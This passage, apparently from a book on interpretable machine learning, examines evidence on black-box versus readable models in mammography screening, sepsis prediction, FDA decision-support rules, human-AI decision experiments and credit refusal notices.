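European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may see a cancer that the other misses. But many countries are short of radiologists, and most women screened don't have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

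Women came for screening as usual at four sites in southwest Sweden, and could opt out. After each mammogram, the system that stores the images randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew which group they were in. The radiologists knew but couldn't choose which group to read. Before each session they rolled a die, and a 4, 5 or 6 meant reading for the AI group.

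In that group, Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks on suspicious spots after reading the image without them. They were told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

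At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial tested the software and the radiologists together. A radiologist can check a spot the software marks and disagree, without knowing how the software chose it. But if the software gives a low score to a mammogram that shows a cancer, only one radiologist reads it, with no mark to check.

The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined, and set a minimum of 3 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group. The figure was 6.1, compared with 5.1 with ordinary reading, so the trial continued. This resembles the staged drug testing that LeCun described.

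### Cancers found and cancers missed

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the screening results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for at least two years, and the last row of the table comes from their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

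| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The number of women called back who turned out not to have cancer was almost the same, at 772 and 765.

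Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and detecting them may lead to unnecessary surgery. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one due. These tend to be more dangerous, and a good screening programme has few of them.

Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, and the upper end was just inside the limit. The conditional mandate would need a margin of this kind.

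The trial doesn't establish that the software prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report based on the journal's press text, says the software reduced them by 12%. There were 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. But if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 40% of the time.

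Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355). They count a cancer as caught if screening found it and as missed if it appeared as an interval cancer. Two large groups formed at random should have about the same number of cancers, but the AI group has 65 more. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may be harmless, and finding them raises the percentage caught without helping the women.

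Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that most of the extra cancers mattered. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the remaining 23 were the highest grade. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because if the software only found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer to find next time. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

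Even so, this is strong evidence for using a black box. The network nearly halved the radiologists' reading without a large rise in missed cancers, and the researchers established this without knowing how it computed its scores. Few medical models have come as close to meeting the fourth step of London's regime, a prospective trial against standard care.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. The first women joined in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, so a clinic that buys the software after the trial may well receive a later version. Testers could run a new version on the trial's stored mammograms and count the cancers that would be read by one radiologist instead of two. That would catch a serious decline, but it wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the new scores and marks.

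The results may not hold elsewhere either. All the mammograms came from one make of machine in one country, and a network can pick up on features of the equipment, as the chest x-ray networks did. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they can't say whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone, so the trial didn't test leaving a new radiologist alone with the software. A clinic using the software would also need radiologists in reserve, because Transpara failed to process 342 mammograms, which radiologists then read in the ordinary way.

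*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two other studies that found 17% and 18% more cancers with AI support. Neither study assigned women at random, so the groups they compared may have differed in other ways.

According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using such software. In it, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that starting is fairly easy because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. She also told ecancer that clinics should use only tested tools and monitor them continuously. A region that used a tested tool without monitoring it would be relying on a result from other clinics, and possibly from an older version of the software.

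### AsymMirai, a more readable model for mammograms

MASAI compared Transpara with a second radiologist, not with an interpretable model, so it can't show whether the network needed to be opaque. Rudin accepts that complicated neural networks dominate image recognition, which might suggest that a conditional mandate would have little effect on images. Her group has tried to build an interpretable model for a related task, predicting which women will develop breast cancer in the next few years.

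Mirai is the best-known model for predicting breast cancer risk from screening images. According to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis prediction*, its developers trained it on 210,819 screening examinations from one Boston hospital. It converts each of the four standard images, two of each breast, into a set of numbers. Further layers combine these numbers, estimate the woman's risk factors, and produce a risk for each of the next five years. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* calls Mirai largely a black box and says it is unclear why the model seems to perform well.

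Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who helped create a forerunner of Mirai, calls the black box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, partly because doctors already depend on scanners whose workings they don't understand. She adds that models can capture patterns too subtle for the human eye, and asks whether patients should go without the benefit because people can't see those patterns.

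Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2024) investigated in *AsymMirai* whether much of Mirai's success came from a pattern that people can see. Radiologists routinely compare a woman's two breasts, because a difference between them can be an early sign of disease. AsymMirai keeps the first part of Mirai, which turns each image into a map of features, and replaces the rest with a simple comparison. It lines up the maps of the left and right breasts, measures how much they differ at each place, and bases its risk estimate on the place where they differ most, which a radiologist can then examine in the image.

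The team tested both models on mammograms from more than 80,000 patients at Emory University in Atlanta. For predicting cancer within a year, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 and Mirai 0.84. For predicting cancer within five years, the figures were 0.66 and 0.71. Chance is very unlikely to explain either gap.

The simpler model therefore ranks about 50 more of every thousand pairs of women in the wrong order. Under a mandate with a narrow margin, the two models wouldn't count as equal, and hospitals could keep using Mirai. But Mirai's accuracy varies by more than this from place to place. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports scores of 0.76 to 0.81 in American, Swedish and Taiwanese tests, on a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for how soon cancers appear. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk in Mexican women*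 reports 0.63 on the same measure. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes another large comparison, in which Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.67, against 0.61 for a standard clinical formula.

A clinic in Mexico would have to test both models on its own patients before concluding that AsymMirai would serve it just as well, because AsymMirai might lose as much accuracy there as Mirai did.

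The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.68, so one set of scores accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the other. AsymMirai would therefore be a poor explanation of why Mirai gave a particular woman a high score, though it can still be a useful model in its own right.

However, AsymMirai is only partly readable. A neural network still produces the feature maps, so a doctor can see where the model finds a difference between the breasts but not exactly what it treats as a difference. She can dismiss the finding if the model points to a fold of skin, but if it points to ordinary-looking tissue, she can't tell whether it has found an early sign of cancer or made a mistake. A law that required every step of the calculation to have a meaning would exclude AsymMirai, even though doctors can question its results much more easily than Mirai's.

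AsymMirai's readability may also help doctors judge when to rely on it. In 183 patients for whom it highlighted the same place year after year, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92. The researchers selected this small group after the fact, so the analysis should be repeated on other patients before doctors act on it.

A mandate that covered images would have to specify how much accuracy a hospital must give up for this kind of partial understanding. Rudin's reporting duty avoids that problem because the seller of a model like Mirai would only have to publish the gap of 0.05, and a hospital could decide whether it mattered for the decision at hand. The hospital might accept a less accurate model for suggesting an extra scan, which a doctor will review, but not for telling women that they can safely skip a screening. In either case it would want a trial, since the evidence for both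 models comes mainly from old records. Neither result shows how well an interpretable substitute for Transpara could perform, because detecting an existing cancer is a different task from predicting a future one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis can kill quickly and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to predict which patients will develop it. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, released a model for this in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The model's form was simple enough for an expert to examine, but like COMPAS, it was a black box because it was proprietary.

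Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021), Wong and a different group of colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, much closer than Epic's figures to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

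With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Of the patients it flagged, 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843. An alert was most likely to help these 183 patients, who made up one in every 38 flagged.

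Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest several reasons why Epic's results differed from those of outside researchers. Epic had compared its predictions with labels that didn't come from clinical criteria for sepsis, and the model may not have worked as well at other hospitals. It also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can score well by flagging infections they already suspect.

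Anyone who saw a list of the inputs and knew how hospitals treat sepsis could have raised this objection before any hospital used the model. Publishing the formula would therefore have helped, as Rudin would expect, but only a test could show that the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

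### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version built from boosted trees, which would be harder to understand than the first even if Epic published it. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before they switch it on. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better in every system and on every measure. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were roughly right.

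The more opaque model made better predictions than the simpler one it replaced, but Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of the model's design and added the local adjustment. The study had no logistic regression with the same improvements, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the boosted trees. The conditional mandate would have required somebody to build and test such a regression.

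The alerts remain a burden. Of every 1,000 Michigan visits in the study, 41 involved sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the model flags about 25 patients with sepsis and 163 without. To get warning of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case, depending on the hospital. Suppressing repeated alerts reduces the interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

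Even the 60% figure is too high, because the study excluded some sepsis cases. The new model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then and had no blood count result. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model gave warning in about 42% of cases.

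Hospitals can't copy each other's settings either. In the study, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and staff would have seen no sign of this on the screen.

The test is also partly circular. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that the rate of sepsis didn't change when the new version arrived and that the hospitals already had alerts from the old one, so the effect is probably small.

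Their study wasn't designed to show whether the alerts save lives. A randomised trial could test this. Until then, a hospital knows that the second version predicts sepsis better than the first, but not whether interrupting its nurses so often helps patients. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install such tools without even checking their predictions on local patients.

### When American law accepts understanding in place of review

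In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians, through a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's latest guidance on the exemption. A program must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
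2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A program that meets all four isn't legally a device, so its developer doesn't need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The fourth condition is close to Rudin's reasoning, because it rests on the assumption that a doctor who can examine the basis for a recommendation can catch its mistakes. For exempt software, the law in effect relies on the doctor's understanding instead of a regulator's review.

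The first condition rules out every program that reads mammograms, however easy it is to understand. AsymMirai would count as a device, just as Transpara and Mirai do. This is a sensible precaution, because seeing which part of an image a model relied on doesn't show how often the model is right. But it also means that imaging software developers can't avoid FDA review by making a model easier to understand.

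Sepsis alerts fall outside the exemption too. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, partly because a clinician who must act at once has no time to review the basis of the alarm. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, and the agency expects time pressure to make this worse. Even a sepsis score with three published rules would therefore be a device. This seems right, because a nurse's understanding of a model isn't a safeguard if she has no time to think about it.

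The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in 2022 (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026), four years after Epic released its first sepsis alert model. The guidance describes only the agency's current thinking and doesn't bind anyone by itself.

The current version dates from January 2026. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth, along with how much the software automates the decision. The FDA also says it won't enforce the device rules against some programs that recommend a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. For example, a program may predict a patient's future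 risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the FDA will treat it as a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

The fourth condition doesn't require an interpretable model. The FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and what data they used, report the results of validation studies, and give the doctor relevant facts about the patient, even if the software is complicated or proprietary. One of its examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, that reads a woman's medical record and latest mammography report and suggests what her doctor might do next. The program fails the condition because the doctor can't tell which facts it used, how the developer separated the training cases from the test cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

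A developer might try to fix the last fault by adding a post-hoc list of the most important variables for each patient. The exemption would be safer if the FDA accepted such lists only from developers who had shown that the lists accurately reflect how the model produces its output.

A readable program can also be inaccurate. The invented hospital's scorecard might well qualify for the exemption if it advised doctors on follow-up care, since its inputs come from patients' records and anyone can add up the points. A doctor could see why a patient scored four, but not whether 10% or 40% of patients with that score come back. To know that, she needs results from patients like hers. The FDA recommends that developers supply such results, but no regulator checks them before a hospital starts using exempt software.

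## Experiments on whether people use interpretable models better

The American exemption for medical software assumes that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will catch its mistakes. Rudin assumes much the same about judges. Researchers can test this by giving some people a model they can read and others only its predictions, then comparing the two groups' decisions.

A readable scorecard might help nurses in the invented hospital make better decisions about individual patients. Even if an experiment finds that it doesn't, the scorecard could be useful in other ways. The analyst who built it might notice a fault, as the pneumonia project's doctors did with the asthma rule, and a patient who was refused a home visit might find a mistake in her score and appeal.

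### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. One version of the model used only two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used eight. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, but everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so people's estimates could differ only because of how the researchers presented the model.

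The researchers recruited 1,250 people online for the first experiment. About 250 people saw each of four versions of a model, which had few or many inputs and visible or hidden weights, and another 252 had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning their real prices, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

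People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights. Following the model more closely could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its prices.

The last two apartments were unusual. The researchers invented one, which had three bathrooms and only one bedroom. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, far too much for an apartment of that size. People who saw the model's weights could have noticed this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People estimated its price better without a model than with one, and those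 who saw the weights did worse than those who saw only the prediction.

This is close to a direct test of Rudin's argument about the judge who knows something the model leaves out. The two-input model did not use the number of bedrooms. Participants could see both that omission and how many bedrooms there were, but they still didn't correct the price enough.

The second experiment, with 750 people and apartment prices cut to a tenth, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Showing people the model's weights did no harm this time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment, and that guessing the model's high price had raised their own estimates.

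In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the researchers dropped the guessing step and warned half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but made no significant difference if they did.

So a better procedure can prevent the harm, but people who could see the model's weights were still no better at correcting its mistakes than people who couldn't. However, the participants were members of the public paid at most $2.50 for a short task, and a doctor who uses the same score every day might learn where it goes wrong.

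### Clinicians and biased models

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and her co-authors published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose each patient. According to The Hospitalist, 231 of them saw only a model's predictions, while 226 also saw explanations. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the chest x-ray the model had relied on.

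Without a model, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for these models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the over-80s, but they didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

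A biased model without heatmaps would lead to about 113 fewer correct diagnoses per thousand, while a sound one would lead to 29 more. A hospital would need to use the sound model about four times as often as the biased one for the gains to offset the losses.

This experiment tested post-hoc explanations, not interpretable models. To find the bias from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, connect thin bones with old age, and realise that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. An interpretable model might list "aged 80 or over: three points towards pneumonia", which would be much easier to question, though clinicians might still have overlooked it, as people overlooked the price of an extra bathroom. The result therefore supports Rudin's criticism of saliency maps but is little evidence for or against her mandate.

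### Readers of brain recordings

The most encouraging result for interpretable models comes from a team that includes Rudin. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a neural network that sorts EEGs, or recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and everything else. It classifies each new recording by scoring its similarity to 45 stored examples, so a reader can look at the closest example and judge whether the two look alike.

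Eight people who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every reader improved, by 11 to 39 points. Five of the eight had help in the second session, so practice may explain some of their gains. But the three who had help first still scored an average of 20 points higher with it.

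This doesn't show that readability helped, because Barnett and colleagues only compared how the same readers did with and without the model. The screen also showed a bar chart of the probability the model assigned to each pattern, which a black box could supply too. One participant said "it is useful to have the probabilities". To separate the two effects, some readers would need to see the predictions of an equally accurate black box without any stored examples.

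The team did compare the network with a black box on accuracy alone. The network's average AUC was 0.91, against 0.89 for the black box. Part of the difference may be because the network used 50 seconds of each recording, while the black box was designed for ten. When the team repeatedly resampled the test patients at random, the interpretable model had the higher AUC 77% of the time, short of the usual 95% standard. Still, it was at least about as accurate as the black box, so Rudin's conditional mandate would probably require hospitals to use it even if readers gained nothing from the examples.

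It is only partly interpretable, like AsymMirai. A doctor can see which example the network matched to a recording, but has to work out which features of the recording led to the match.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study that separated the effect of predictions from that of explanations, although the explanations were post-hoc saliency maps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and the maps. The gain from adding the maps was too small to distinguish from chance.

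### What the pooled results show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies and found the same pattern. People given predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary), but better than people given predictions alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, these gains would be about five points and one point.

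Even the smaller gain may be exaggerated. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but 0.05 in those with the lowest, which could easily be due to chance. Haag grouped the studies by risk of bias and by type of explanation, but not by whether the underlying model was interpretable, so we can't tell from his averages whether interpretable models do better than explained black boxes.

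An earlier analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and two co-authors covered 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these experiments in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* and found that few told participants the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both, they scored 0.30 above it, but this figure rests on only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

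If feedback matters, explanations may help least in some of the decisions where people most want them. A radiologist can eventually learn which women had cancer, but a parole board can't learn whether the prisoners it keeps in would have reoffended.

Explanations do help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments and finds that explanations made people better at spotting deceptive text but hardly better at judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations gave people little information they couldn't already see. People are poor at detecting deception without help, and were right only 51.1% of the time in a study of hotel reviews that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the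 AI alone beat both the person and the team. In such cases an explanation may help just by making people more likely to follow the AI's recommendation. Letting the AI decide would be more accurate still, but it would remove the human check that a mandate is partly meant to strengthen.

### Following advice that is wrong

An explanation that persuades people to follow good advice may also persuade them to follow bad advice, which researchers call overreliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people follow an AI's predictions more often but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw the predictions without explanations already followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones.

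*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians also often can't tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased clinicians' trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

An experiment can detect whether people follow advice blindly only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice in the study was correct, so following it blindly would have produced a perfect score. Asking doctors what they think of explanations isn't enough either. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on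 prescribing for sepsis, found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and whether they followed the advice.

Explaining a model before people use it may work better than adding details to every case. In two experiments, *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested experts who could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and delegated more often and more effectively. Learning a model's overall logic is more like studying a scorecard than looking at a heatmap, so this is some evidence that understanding a model helps people decide when to use it.

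### Finding faults and appealing

None of these experiments measured whether developers find more faults in a readable model, or whether people who can read a model appeal more successfully. In the apartment study, though, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did find a fault by reading the model. They saw the $350,000 weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would overvalue extra ones, and designed the three-bathroom apartment accordingly. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Participants who saw the same weight mostly failed to use it, but they were trying to price apartments, while the researchers were looking for a weakness and had plenty of time.

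Like the asthma rule, this is a single case. Researchers could measure the benefit by planting faults in several models and counting the faults that developers find with and without readable workings. They could also include developers who have only test results, since advocates of testing would say tests find the same faults.

The most relevant result for appeals is how well people could guess the model's predictions. A prisoner who finds a wrong answer on his form and can work out his own score can show how much the mistake changed it. Glenn Rodríguez found such a mistake but couldn't show its effect, because the COMPAS weights were secret. Seeing the weights helped people guess the two-input model's predictions, but with eight inputs, people who saw the weights guessed worse than people who didn't. Someone preparing an appeal would have more time than the participants and could use a calculator,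 so he might manage eight inputs or more, but he would still need an official willing to correct the mistake.

A mandate could make a model readable for developers and the people it affects without putting its workings on every decision-maker's screen. The invented hospital could publish its scorecard, then run a trial to see whether nurses do better with all the points or only the total. A trial would be worthwhile even for a simple score, since the published score in Dane County didn't improve judges' decisions. The apartment researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and showing the workings only on request.

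## Credit refusals and the laws that require reasons

An American court can use a COMPAS score without telling the defendant how the program weighed his answers, but a lender that refuses someone a loan has to give reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires this, as does Regulation B, the detailed rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes under the Act. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lender has 30 days to send a notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant she can ask for them.

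A lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, it can't just tell the applicant that she missed its qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. But the CFPB's official commentary sets no number of reasons and advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

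### Reasons from a points score

Suppose an applicant owes $8,000 on a credit card with a $10,000 limit. Her accounts are three years old on average, she has made one late payment, and she has recently applied for credit twice. She scores 115 on the lender's scorecard, which has a pass mark of 165.

The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons the lender gives her. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

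| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance, 80% of limit | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Age of accounts, three years | 20 | 40 | 55 |
| One late payment | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Two recent applications | 45 | 40 | 42 |
| Total | 115 | 170 | 185 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant loses the most points on her card balance (30 points behind), but compared with all applicants, she loses the most on the age of her accounts (35 points behind). So the main reason for her refusal depends on the comparison group, even with a scorecard that anyone can read.

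She also can't tell from the reasons what would change the decision. If a low card balance earns 55 points, paying off most of her debt would gain her 40 but leave her ten short, so she would also have to wait for the late payment to drop off her record. She could work this out in a minute from the scorecard, but the lender doesn't have to show it to her.

### Reasons from a complex model

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). In a further circular, the bureau told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless those were the actual reasons (CFPB, 2023). The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Federal Regulatory Developments*, the law firm WBK lists several documents on AI and refusal notices among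 those withdrawn.

The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), another law firm, Venable, advises lenders to check their policies against the law itself and warns that state regulators and private lawsuits will continue to shape what the law requires of them. A lender that uses a black-box model must therefore still give reasons for refusing credit, but has less official advice on how to find them.

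Boosted trees have no column of points to compare, so the lender has to experiment on the model. Suppose the same applicant applies to a second lender, which refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. Its boosted trees put hers at 19%. The lender takes a typical approved borrower, with a 5% risk, and swaps in the applicant's facts, separately and then together. Her card balance alone raises the risk to 9%, and her account age alone raises it to 7%. Together they raise it to 19%, and her other facts make no difference.

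The balance adds four percentage points if the lender changes it first and 12 if it changes it second. A widely used method, Shapley values, takes the average over every possible order:

- card balance: (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 percentage points
- age of accounts: (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 percentage points

Together these account for the whole difference between 5% and 19%. They come from running the model itself, so they are better evidence of what it computes than a simpler imitation would be. But they don't show the most useful fact, which is that the applicant was refused for the combination of a high balance and a short history, and would not have been refused for either alone.

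The figures also depend on the borrower the lender chose for comparison. If that person's accounts had also been three years old, the balance would have accounted for the full 12-point difference, and the applicant would have received a different list of reasons from the same model and data.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with the messages that come with credit scores. A person may be told both that her low use of credit is good and that she has too few accounts, so she can't tell whether to borrow more or less. Both messages could be true, since she could open accounts and leave them unused. A scorecard could produce the same two messages, but if she could see the scorecard, she would know how a new account would affect her score.

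### The 2018 FICO challenge

Rudin and her co-authors argue in that paper that lenders could avoid the problem by using a model people can read. They had made the case three years earlier in a contest run by FICO, the company behind the main American consumer credit score. FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for lines of credit secured on the applicants' homes, each with 23 facts from credit records. Contestants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain both their model as a whole and its individual predictions.

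Rudin and Radin later wrote that the goal of FICO's contest was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by submitting a model that needed no separate explanation. In its announcement, FICO asked only for models with both high accuracy and explainability. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), Chen, Rudin and the rest of the team say that the guidelines didn't necessarily ask for a readable model. They suspected that FICO might prefer a "secret sauce", and admitted that they may have served its customers' needs more than its own.

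Their model sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, such as late payments or the age of accounts. Each group has a small scorecard that gives its own estimate of the risk, and a final scorecard combines the ten estimates:

risk from one group = σ(constant + points for each fact in the group)

overall risk = σ(constant + w₁ × risk₁ + … + w₁₀ × risk₁₀)

Here σ is the formula that turned scores into risks in the pneumonia model. One group contains only an outside estimate of the borrower's risk. An estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The team also restricted the model so that facts such as a longer credit history could never raise the estimated risk. They say this prevents absurd reasons for refusal.

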